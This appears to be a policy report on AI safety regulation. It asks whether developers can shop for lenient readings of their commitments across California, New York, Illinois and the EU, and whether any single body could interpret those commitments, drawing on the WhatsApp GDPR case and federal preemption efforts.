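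Critics object to using California's SB 53 as the model for a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should require reasonable safeguards and let federal agencies set standards and hold companies to them. SB 53 only has an agency recommend updates to the legislature. In November 2025 the group held up New York's RAISE Act as a better example, but within four months New York had replaced most of it with California's text. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list of proposed rules, and notes that the company had said nothing about a harsher Florida proposal that included criminal sanctions.

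OpenAI answers that "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place", according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi could in principle accept a national law on this basis if it held developers accountable in practice and left their legal liability intact.

Another problem with treating the states as laboratories is that only California's law is in force so far. The three states have shown that their legislatures can agree on a text, but not that the text means the same thing in each state or works in even one. The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" has two plausible meanings in California. New York and Illinois copied it without choosing between them, and Congress could easily do the same.

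Matching words may also make later disagreements harder to notice. Ray Ball warned in 2006 that a common accounting label could hide differences in practice from investors, and a developer's lawyers could similarly assume that three identical definitions will be applied in the same way. They might approve one compliance plan for all three states and learn only from a lawsuit that New York takes a stricter view. Lawsuits may be rare, since only the attorneys general can sue over a framework. The states' annual incident reports are unlikely to reveal such differences, because all three laws call for anonymised, combined figures. If New York reported more incidents than California, an outsider could not tell whether more had gone wrong there or its officials were reading "loss of control" more broadly.

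## Whether developers can shop for the most lenient reading

If a developer learned that three states interpret the same definition in three different ways, it would want the most lenient state to judge it. Forum-shopping means choosing the authority that will judge one's conduct in the hope of a favourable reading. Faveri and colleagues list preventing "regulatory venue shopping" by international firms as one reason to make AI rules more consistent.

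A company that stops selling in a strict jurisdiction is not forum-shopping, because it has given up the market and no longer needs approval there. Moving a headquarters counts only if the location determines which authority judges the company and the company moved for that reason. Lobbying for a weaker law is not forum-shopping, because it changes the wording that every authority will apply.

The argument that developers will shop for readings has four premises:

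1. Authorities read the same commitment differently, and a developer can tell in advance which of them will be lenient.
2. The developer can choose which authority reads its commitment.
3. That choice limits what the other authorities can do.
4. The developer gains more from the choice than it pays for it.

A developer that sells everywhere has to satisfy every authority, so a lenient reading in California helps little if EU authorities can still read the commitment more strictly. Lul Adan, the Somali refugee whom Germany had turned away, was in a different position because she needed only one country to accept a wide reading of "persecuted".

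Jurisdictions will probably read the same commitment differently, but developers cannot yet plan around the differences. There are no published findings on safety frameworks, so a developer that wanted a lenient reading would have to guess where to find one. It might guess California, which holds a company only to its own promises, but a California court could still read those promises strictly.

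### What connects a developer to each law

Under the frontier AI laws, an authority's power over a developer hardly depends on where the company is based, so moving would do little to help the developer get a more lenient reading of its commitment.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the Future of Life Institute, this includes a developer that builds its model into its own product and sells that product in the EU. So a developer could not avoid the Act by offering Europeans only a chatbot without releasing the underlying model.

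A harder case is a developer that sells its model only in the United States, to a customer who builds it into software and sells that software in Germany. The institute thinks the Act could cover that developer too because, under one of its recitals, the duties should apply when a model is part of a larger system. Nobody has confirmed this in practice.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold, without specifying where. Read literally, it would include a company in Beijing with no Californian customers. A court would probably require some link to the state, because the Dormant Commerce Clause, a US constitutional doctrine, limits how far one state may burden commerce in the others.

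Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. MultiState notes that California has no such provision and that New York's could help protect the Act from a constitutional challenge. A model that answers questions from a bank in Manhattan is surely "deployed" at least partly in New York, though a developer with all its servers in Virginia might argue that the model operates there.

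Large developers need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, and METR reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so Chicago, for example, cannot enforce its own reading of a developer's commitment.

| | What connects a developer to the regime | Would moving its headquarters break the connection? |
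|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market | No |
| California | Training a frontier model; the law names no place | Probably not, if it still does business in the state |
| New York | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | Not if people there can still use the model |
| Illinois | Training a frontier model; operating one in the state also requires a filing | Probably not, if it still operates there |
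| UK | No frontier AI law | No legal connection to break |

The one real effect of leaving California would be on employees who report dangers, because SB 53's protections for them apply to people based in the state, according to METR. If a developer moved its safety staff to Texas, California's attorney general could still sue the company but might hear less about what had gone wrong.

### How a Dublin address selected WhatsApp's regulator

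Under European data protection law, by contrast, a company's location determines its main regulator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a company that operates across the EU a lead authority in the country of its main establishment, usually its European head office. That authority investigates the company and drafts the decision.

Most American technology giants have their European head offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of them, as the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge Irish fine* explains. Many opened offices in Dublin years before the GDPR existed, and low taxes were an obvious draw, so it would be hard to prove that any went there for the regulator. But the rule makes forum-shopping possible, and the WhatsApp case shows how much a company can gain from it.

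WhatsApp Ireland had its only establishment in Dublin. In December 2018 the Irish commission began to investigate whether the company told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including non-users whose phone numbers it had collected from its users' contacts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), the commission sent a draft decision to the other national authorities on 24 December 2020. The commission had found that WhatsApp gave its users 59 per cent of the information the law required and gave non-users none, and it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

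Eight of around 40 authorities objected, according to RTÉ. Two were from Germany, which has federal and state authorities, and the others were from France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. The German federal authority called the fine "hardly noticeable for the undertaking" and calculated that it came to at most 11 cents per person affected. Ireland suggested compromises, but none satisfied all the objectors.

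On 3 June 2021 Ireland referred the dispute to the Board, which brings the national authorities together. The Board can bind the lead authority by a two-thirds majority of its members, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline.

Part of the dispute came from Ireland and the Board reading the same rule differently. Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, when a company breaks several provisions through the same or linked activities, the total fine "shall not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement". Ireland took this "amount" to be the fine it had set for WhatsApp's worst breach, so the lesser breaches added nothing to the total. WhatsApp agreed, but the Board took the "amount" to be the legal maximum for a breach of that kind, which for a large company can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. If an authority would fine a company €40 million for its worst breach and €20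 million for another, the total cannot exceed €40 million on Ireland's reading but can be €60 million on the Board's.

The authorities also disagreed about how to use turnover in setting a fine. The German authority wanted a fine large enough to affect the profits of the whole Facebook group. The Irish authority said turnover served to calculate the maximum fine, and other factors determined the fine itself. The Board decided that turnover could count towards both the maximum and the fine itself. These answers would apply to any company, so the authorities were disagreeing about the law, not about WhatsApp.

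On 28 July 2021 the Board told Ireland to find additional breaches and set a higher fine. It rejected Hungary and Italy's objection that WhatsApp broke the rules intentionally, agreeing with Ireland that the evidence showed only negligence. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2022) records the fine of €225 million, reprimand and order to comply that Ireland issued on 20 August 2021. The fine was four and a half times the top of the range Ireland had proposed. The other authorities left the overwhelming majority of Ireland's findings uncontested (The Journal, 2021).

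WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in Ireland's High Court and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case because it considered the Board's decision only a step towards the Irish one. The EU's highest court reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), a press release on the judgment, WhatsApp could sue because the Board's decision bound Ireland and left it no discretion. More than seven years after the investigation began, the court sent the case back to the General Court to decide, among other things, whether WhatsApp had broken the rules.

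Another case tested whether a lead authority can decline to investigate further. In 2018 three people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data, and the Irish commission was again the lead authority. Privacy Daily's *EU General Court Irish DPCs Refusal to Probe Meta WhatsApp is Unlawful* (2025) reports that the General Court ruled against the commission in January 2025.

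Because WhatsApp's EU base is in Ireland, its lead regulator was the Irish Data Protection Commission, which read the fining rule the same way the company did. But the other authorities could overrule the commission, and they did. WhatsApp may have gained more from delay than from leniency. The Irish Examiner reports that the commission has collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion it has fined large technology companies, because of lengthy legal challenges. The size of those fines also makes it hard to call the commission simply lenient.

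### No lead country for AI models

For general-purpose models, the AI Act has no equivalent of the lead authority. The European Commission has exclusive power to supervise the developers of these models and acts through the AI Office. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for the EU Code, but that gives no Irish regulator power over OpenAI's safety framework. The Commission also remains the supervisor wherever a foreign developer appoints the EU representative that the Act generally requires it to have.

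The European Commission's *Recital 162* justifies this arrangement as the best use of EU-level expertise. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a reason closer to the WhatsApp case: by fining developers directly, the Commission avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement across 27 national authorities.

National authorities still have a role, but they can only add scrutiny. They may ask the Commission to use its powers over a developer when they need help with their own work on AI products. Companies that build on a model may complain about its developer. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to the Future of Life Institute. A strict authority in The Hague could therefore prompt an investigation that a lenient one in Dublin could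 not block.

A single regulator can still be lenient. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU increase its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. If the Office lacks the staff to check frameworks closely, every developer benefits, wherever it is based.

Being based in Dublin still matters for privacy, because the GDPR continues to apply to AI companies. If a chatbot leaked its users' conversations, Ireland's Data Protection Commission might lead the privacy investigation while the AI Office examined whether the developer had kept its safety promises.

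### Refusing the Code or releasing late

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which gave it some control over the text that the AI Office will interpret, but it could not choose a different regulator to do the interpreting.

Control over the text could be valuable, because a company that has not signed can argue that it is not bound by the Code's wider duties, such as reporting stolen weights. But the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they follow the Code. Christoph expects non-signatories to receive more requests for information and to have to answer in more detail.

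A company can also sign individual chapters of the Code. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency or copyright chapters, so its position on severe risks is the same as OpenAI's. A developer that signed only the other two would be in the same position on safety as Meta.

Delaying a European release is a more promising tactic. A developer that launched a model in America in March and in Europe in September would have six months to see how American officials reacted before it owed the AI Office a report on that model. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next image-processing Llama models out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, although its main concern was data protection.

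Releasing a model later in Europe only postpones the AI Office's reading. The office will still apply the same rules when the model arrives, possibly with six months of evidence from American users. Signatories of the Code have also accepted duties that begin during development. And a customer might bring the model into Europe inside its own product before the developer is ready.

The cost of avoiding the EU depends on how long a developer stays away. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion a year, a fifth of them in the EU, would face a maximum fine under the AI Act of 3 per cent of worldwide sales, or €600 million. Leaving the EU would cost it €4 billion in sales every year. If it earns more than 15 cents of profit on each euro of those sales, it would lose more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine every year. Holding back one model for a few months costs far less than leaving,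 so developers are more likely to delay a model than to leave.

The American penalties give developers even less reason to rearrange their business. A first violation costs a large developer at most $1 million. Fines for several violations could total more, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might hurt it more than the fine, but neither would justify giving up customers in California or New York.

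### An early ruling to cite elsewhere

A developer that cannot choose a single regulator to interpret its commitments might still try to influence which regulator interprets them first. If California's attorney general announced that a framework's promise of "appropriate" safeguards required only a documented internal review, the developer would quote that interpretation to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office would not have to follow it, but officials who are short of time may be glad to use California's reasoning.

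Such a ruling is hard to get. The attorney general has no duty under SB 53 to approve a framework in advance, and the absence of a lawsuit doesn't give a developer a reading to cite.

The AI Act offers a better opportunity. Before the Commission orders a developer to take measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation this way without a finding that they broke the law. A developer could present such a decision to California's authorities as evidence that it had complied. California's lawyers could reply that the Commission had accepted new promises and never decided whether the company broke the old ones. SB 53 also does not defer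 to European approval.

Illinois comes closest to letting a developer choose who interprets its commitments, because each large developer will pick the firm that audits its compliance. If a firm is known for reading "adequate" generously, developers have a reason to hire it. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so it could cite a favorable result to officials in New York and California, whose laws are very similar.

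Illinois law limits which auditors a developer can choose. According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor must also explain any material deviation from the rules. These conditions are better at excluding corrupt auditors than lenient ones. But the auditor's opinion does not bind the Illinois attorney general or anyone in another state.

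### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Some observers expect developers to choose strict standards over lenient ones. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did when they applied the GDPR worldwide to avoid running separate systems. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, who similarly thinks the Californian and New York laws may become a "de facto federal standard".

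There are good technical reasons to expect this. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and most of the safeguards it trains into the model work the same way in every country. If the EU Code requires the developer to test whether the model can manipulate people, the developer will already have the results when New York asks about other risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each written one compliance document for several laws.

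The prediction works less well for duties that a company can perform separately in each place. If thieves copied a model's weights but hurt nobody, the developer could report the theft to the EU without reporting it to California. Even the GDPR is a mixed precedent, because WhatsApp's Irish and American companies each had their own privacy policy and terms of service.

The EU is strictest on risk, New York on detail and Illinois on audits, so no single standard is strictest overall. A developer that wanted to be safe in every jurisdiction would have to combine all three. Dunne's comparison with Europe also relies mainly on the part of the AI Act that treats AI systems like ordinary products, and Dunne concedes that general-purpose models do not fit that pattern.

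Because developers write their own commitments, they can also protect themselves by promising little, which is easier than seeking a lenient regulator or court or obeying the strictest one. A developer can behave cautiously everywhere and still publish a framework that commits it to little, as OpenAI did when it left its list of cybersecurity safeguards out of the document it designated for California. New York requires detail and the AI Office can reject a weak framework, which limits this tactic, but California's law does little to discourage it.

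When a promise is specific, the strictest reading may determine what the developer does. If one authority requires a filter to keep the risk below a threshold and another requires only a competent assessment, a developer can satisfy both by building a filter that works and documenting why. A developer can't satisfy both authorities when their readings conflict. For example, one might decide that safeguards are "adequate" only if outside experts have examined the model's weights, while another might decide that security is "adequate" only if no outsider can access them.

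## Whether one body will decide what AI safety commitments mean

Accountants who are unsure what a standard requires can ask the Interpretations Committee, but AI developers have no similar body to ask when authorities in New York and Brussels read "adequate" differently. The case for creating one depends on four assumptions: that authorities will read the same words differently often enough to change what developers do, that the harm from these differences will outweigh what anyone can learn from them, that a single body could publish readings that enforcers would follow, and that governments would let it do so.

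How plausible it is that one body will decide what AI safety commitments mean depends on how much that body would cover. The EU already has institutions that interpret single texts such as the EU AI Act. In the United States, giving one body the power to settle the meaning of safety commitments for the whole country would almost certainly take an act of Congress. For a body that covered the whole world, the nearest thing to a common text is the voluntary Seoul commitments.

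### How far the accounting precedent goes

Accountants have disagreed about a shared text even when the facts were identical, for example over whether a bank's rights under its old Greek bonds had "expired". Some disagreement about AI commitments is therefore likely. But an interpreter can resolve only disagreements about meaning, and many conflicts between AI authorities will come from different wording. CSIS finds that the frontier AI regimes it compared largely agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models, companies and risks to cover, and on how large a disaster must be to count. An interpreter could not extend California's law to a model trained with 10^25 operations, because the statute sets the threshold at 10^26. An interpreter could work only on wording that several places share, which for now is mainly the definitions New York and Illinois copied from California and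 the text of a framework that its developer shows to everyone.

Nobody has measured how much harm conflicting readings of AI commitments would do, or what regulators would learn from them. In accounting, much of the burden falls on investors, who cannot easily compare a bank that wrote off a fifth of its Greek bonds with one that wrote off half. In AI, it would fall first on developers, though most of those with framework duties under the state laws can afford lawyers in several places. The effect on the public is less obvious but may matter more. A developer that cannot predict how four authorities will read a specific promise has a reason to make vaguer ones, which tell the public less about how it handles danger.

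The comparison with accounting is weakest on whether one body could decide what the commitments mean. The IASB writes every standard the Committee interprets, so it can amend any standard that produces bad answers. No single body writes the AI commitments. The EU's legislators wrote the AI Act, outside experts drafted the Code, three state legislatures wrote three statutes, and each developer writes its own framework. If a joint committee announced what "materially contribute" means in all three state laws, Illinois legislators who disliked the answer could amend their own definition, and the committee would then have two texts to interpret.

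Even at the IFRS Foundation, the board that writes sustainability reporting standards has no equivalent of the Interpretations Committee, according to the foundation's handbook. International accounting standards existed for more than twenty years before there was a committee to interpret them.

### A dozen companies and four models in seven weeks

ESMA's figures for 2025 imply that about 3,900 companies use IFRS in Europe alone, while METR counted only twelve AI companies with published safety policies.

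The Committee's answers apply to thousands of companies, so one general answer prevents many arguments, and the Committee can describe a transaction without identifying anyone. If a body interpreted the commitments of only a dozen AI companies, everyone would recognise the company behind each question. An answer about OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards would amount to a verdict on OpenAI, which would reasonably expect to present evidence and to appeal, so the body would have to work like a court. Most such questions would also fail the Committee's test of "widespread effect", because a sentence in OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI.

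A single interpreter is also less necessary because the industry is small. With four enforcers and twelve company frameworks, there are at most 48 combinations, and fewer in practice because some of the laws don't cover some of the companies. Officials could discuss each combination directly with one another.

A single body may also struggle to keep up with AI releases. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The Interpretations Committee normally takes comments on a tentative decision for 60 days. If it had published a tentative reading on the day of the first release, the comment period would still have been open when the fourth came out. According to the IFRS Foundation's handbook, the Committee does not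 act as "an urgent issues group" when it develops formal Interpretations. The comment period for a formal Interpretation can be as short as 30 days, but only if the matter is narrow and urgent.

The problem is smaller than the pace of releases suggests, because a ruling on what "adequate" means would cover every later model under the same framework. How fast the words change matters more. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was less than four months old when OpenAI designated a different document for California, without the disputed safeguards. Even a committee that took up the complaint at once would have struggled to answer it before the company moved the sentence out of the enforceable text. Statutory definitions change more slowly, so a careful, slow interpreter would be more useful for laws than for company commitments.

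The remaining difficulty is getting governments to accept one body's readings. Countries adopted IFRS partly because comparable accounts help their companies raise money abroad. Even so, the EU left out passages it disliked, and the SEC accepted the IASB's text for foreign companies but kept reviewing their accounts itself. A government that accepted an outside reading of AI commitments would get no such obvious benefit and would give up some control over a technology with military uses. On 12 June 2026, as CSIS recounts, the US government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. A government that acts this abruptly on security grounds is unlikely to wait for an international committee to consult and agree on a reading.

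### The European Union's two interpreters

The EU has roughly what supporters of a single interpreter want, though only for one text. The AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models throughout the EU, can interpret that text fairly quickly. A developer that disputes a Commission decision can go to the EU's courts, where the Court of Justice has final authority over what EU law means.

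The Court's final reading may take a very long time. More than seven years after Ireland opened its investigation of WhatsApp, the Court had decided only that the company was allowed to sue. If a dispute about "acceptable" risk took as long, a developer that came under investigation in 2027 would still be waiting for an answer in 2034. Until then, developers would have to follow the Office's reading, whether or not the judges later agreed with it.

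That relies heavily on a small staff. The Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Uuk also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Forty specialists might be enough to read a dozen frameworks closely, but they would have more trouble doing so while also investigating break-ins, evaluating models and defending decisions in court.

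Even inside the Commission, more than one team may have to judge the same product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so OpenAI must also assess the risks of ChatGPT's design and use under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk describes, thinks the Digital Services Act and the AI Act can support each other but neither can replace the other. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Without such coordination, the AI Office could accept OpenAI's finding that a model's ability to manipulate people is tolerable, while the team enforcing the Digital Services Act rejects the same finding for ChatGPT. Because the laws differ, the teams would not necessarily be reading the same commitment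 differently, but OpenAI would still get different answers from the Commission.

The Court of Justice is also a serious obstacle to any interpreter above the EU. In 1991 the EU's predecessor negotiated a treaty to extend its market rules to neighbours such as Norway. The treaty copied many of those rules word for word and set up a new court to interpret them. The Court of Justice blocked this arrangement in its *Opinion 1/91* (1991). It reasoned that identical words need not have the same meaning in two texts with different aims, and that the new court's rulings would influence how judges read the original rules. Norway and the others eventually got their own court, which largely follows the Court of Justice. A world body whose readings of "systemic risk" bound the AI Office would probably meet the same objection, but one that only gave advice would not.

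### Federal preemption in the United States

In the United States, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. This is the most likely way for one body to end up deciding what AI safety commitments mean there, and politicians have tried it several times.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then dropped it. That November, Republican lawmakers were promoting another proposal to stop states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. CSIS explains that the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

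An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one has to work through lawsuits and money. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since that December, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even if the task force won every case, its victories would not produce a common interpretation. If a court struck down SB 53, California's attorney general would have one fewer law to interpret, but the remaining authorities would still interpret the same words separately.

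In March 2026, the White House followed the order with recommendations for a federal law. The law firm Jenner & Block concluded in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the recommendations were short on details and would need much legislative work. The firm advised companies to keep preparing to comply with state laws.

Two drafts in Congress have since gone further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the first, the Great American AI Act, in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption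 of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Under a three-year freeze on state laws, a single body would interpret the commitments only temporarily. If the freeze began on 1 January 2027 and covered all three state laws, it would last until the end of 2029. California's attorney general would have had one year to enforce SB 53 before it began, and New York's would have had no time to enforce the RAISE Act. The Illinois duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor, which begin in 2028, would have no effect for their first two years. When the freeze ended, three attorneys general would start interpreting the same definition with almost no rulings to guide them.

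The second draft came from Senate negotiators in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Federal officials would judge whether a developer had been careful enough, regardless of what its framework promised. "Reasonable" is no more precise than "adequate", but one government would be responsible for defining it.

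That government's agencies and courts might not agree at first on what the law requires. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. An agency could issue guidance on the duty of care within months, but appeals courts in San Francisco and New York could each reject it for different reasons, and the disagreement could last until the Supreme Court took a case. Much would also depend on who could sue. If Congress let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, fifty officials could bring cases under the same text.

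A moratorium without a federal rule would be the worst version. It would end conflicts between state readings only because no state would interpret American safety frameworks any more. The developer would again be the main judge of its own promises, as it was in 2023.

Congress does not seem close to passing anything. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but warned that the process might not be quick. The same month, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of either draft will probably have to start again.

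### The White House Accord

While Congress was stalled, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

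The Accord fits on one page. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that more accurately calls it "nonbinding".

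On 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
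| Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's "minimum standards" are internal, so each company can set its own. On 31 January there may be six different minimums, written by the six companies that have to meet them. The Accord thus adds six new texts and up to six new private interpreters to a field that already had many of both. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

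The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may also come to interpret the commitments for the federal government. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, will run a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director. The window ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the companies' standards are due, so the task force could compare the six sets of standards and announce what it considers good enough.

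The task force has already told AI companies that it will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" after an incident, without explaining what adequate action would be. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. But it has means of persuasion that most regulators lack, since its leaders come from the intelligence services, the Defense Department and other parts of the government. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Trump unveils AI task force* that one of these leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can already sue companies for deceiving consumers. If a company falsely told the public that it met its Accord standards, the commission might have a case, and a federal court might have to decide what one of those standards meant.

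None of this would bind California, so a company could satisfy the task force and still face a suit under SB 53. The state's attorney general might even quote the company's Accord standards as evidence of what it considered the minimum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and the text leaves room for later "laws or regulations". A federal law could turn the companies' standards into legal duties, much as California did with their safety frameworks.

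The auditors may influence how the commitments are read more than the officials do. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual audits, and few firms know enough about frontier models to do them. If two or three firms ended up auditing every large developer, for both the Accord and Illinois, they would probably apply one house view of what counts as compliance. Nobody would have appointed them to interpret the commitments, and their opinions would not bind any enforcer. They would also have a conflict of interest familiar from accounting, because the developers they audit would be paying them.

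### Proposals for an international body

The international network of government AI institutes has the best technical knowledge of any existing body that could decide what safety commitments mean. Its members test models before release, and CSIS reports that the American institute, CAISI, now has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the institutes measure what models can do and have no mandate to decide what a developer promised. If they took on that role, they might lose their access to models, because developers grant it partly on the understanding that testers will not prosecute them.

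Their work could still reduce disputes about facts, for instance if the network published an agreed way to measure how often attackers get past a safeguard.

Finland and Norway have proposed a new international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed up and the EU backs it, according to Uuk. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in the autumn that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition, and that talks were under way in forums such as the G7. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax".

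A monitoring body would collect and compare information about AI risks, which is useful but is not interpretation. If it also published regular reports on whether developers were keeping the Seoul commitments, it would have to interpret "adequately mitigated", and enforcers might begin to cite its interpretation. Without American support, though, it would depend on what the leading American developers chose to tell it and what European regulators were allowed to pass on.

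Britain's proposal is broader and vaguer. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

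The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a compact could reach the governments that matter most to frontier AI. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The more governments have to agree, the more likely they are to choose wording that each can interpret in its own way. "Humans must remain in control" could mean that a person approves each important action, that a person can switch the system off, or only that a company has a human chief executive. Unless governments also appoint someone to choose between such meanings, officials could still disagree about what the compact requires.

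| Candidate | What it would interpret | Expertise | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The AI Act and the Code | About 40 people in its safety unit | Can fine and restrict developers, within the EU |
| Court of Justice | The AI Act | Legal | Final, within the EU |
| US agency under a new federal law | Whatever Congress enacts | CAISI already tests models | Depends on the law, and courts would have the last word |
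| Super Intelligence Force | The White House Accord | Intelligence and defence officials | None under the Accord |
| Network of AI institutes | Nothing at present | Strongest on testing | None |
| Finnish–Norwegian body | Nothing at present | Would have to recruit | Proposed as a monitor |
| Manchester Compact | Principles the G20 might adopt | None of its own | None so far |

The bodies that can make binding decisions about what AI safety commitments mean can do so only within their own jurisdictions, and the international bodies have neither binding power nor an agreed text. A single interpreter for the world is therefore very unlikely in the next few years. A single interpreter for the United States is possible, but it depends on Congress, which has repeatedly failed to agree.

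### The case for several readers

Some people would not want a single interpreter even if governments offered one, partly because nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI well. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. It regards California's law as a way to produce evidence for later decisions, and CSIS also values the states as test beds. On this view, fixing the meaning of "adequate" for everyone in 2027 would be a mistake.

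The value of experimentation is a better argument for several laws than for several readings of one law. An experiment is informative only if someone can compare the results. If New York required independent testing before it called a safeguard adequate and California did not, a developer would probably have its model tested once and use the same safeguard in both states, so researchers would see no difference between them. With a dozen companies and very few enforcement decisions, there would also be little to compare. Regulators could learn from each other's reasoning if they published it, but a settlement without findings would give them no reasoning to learn from.

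A stronger reason is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A single interpreter would give a handful of very rich companies just one body to win over, and that body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies do. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Carnegie Endowment's list of contributors. None of these moves is improper, but staff who expected to make similar ones might hesitate to rule against a future employer. Politics is also a risk, because a federal interpreter under the present administration would answer to officials who have opposed state regulation of AI from the start.

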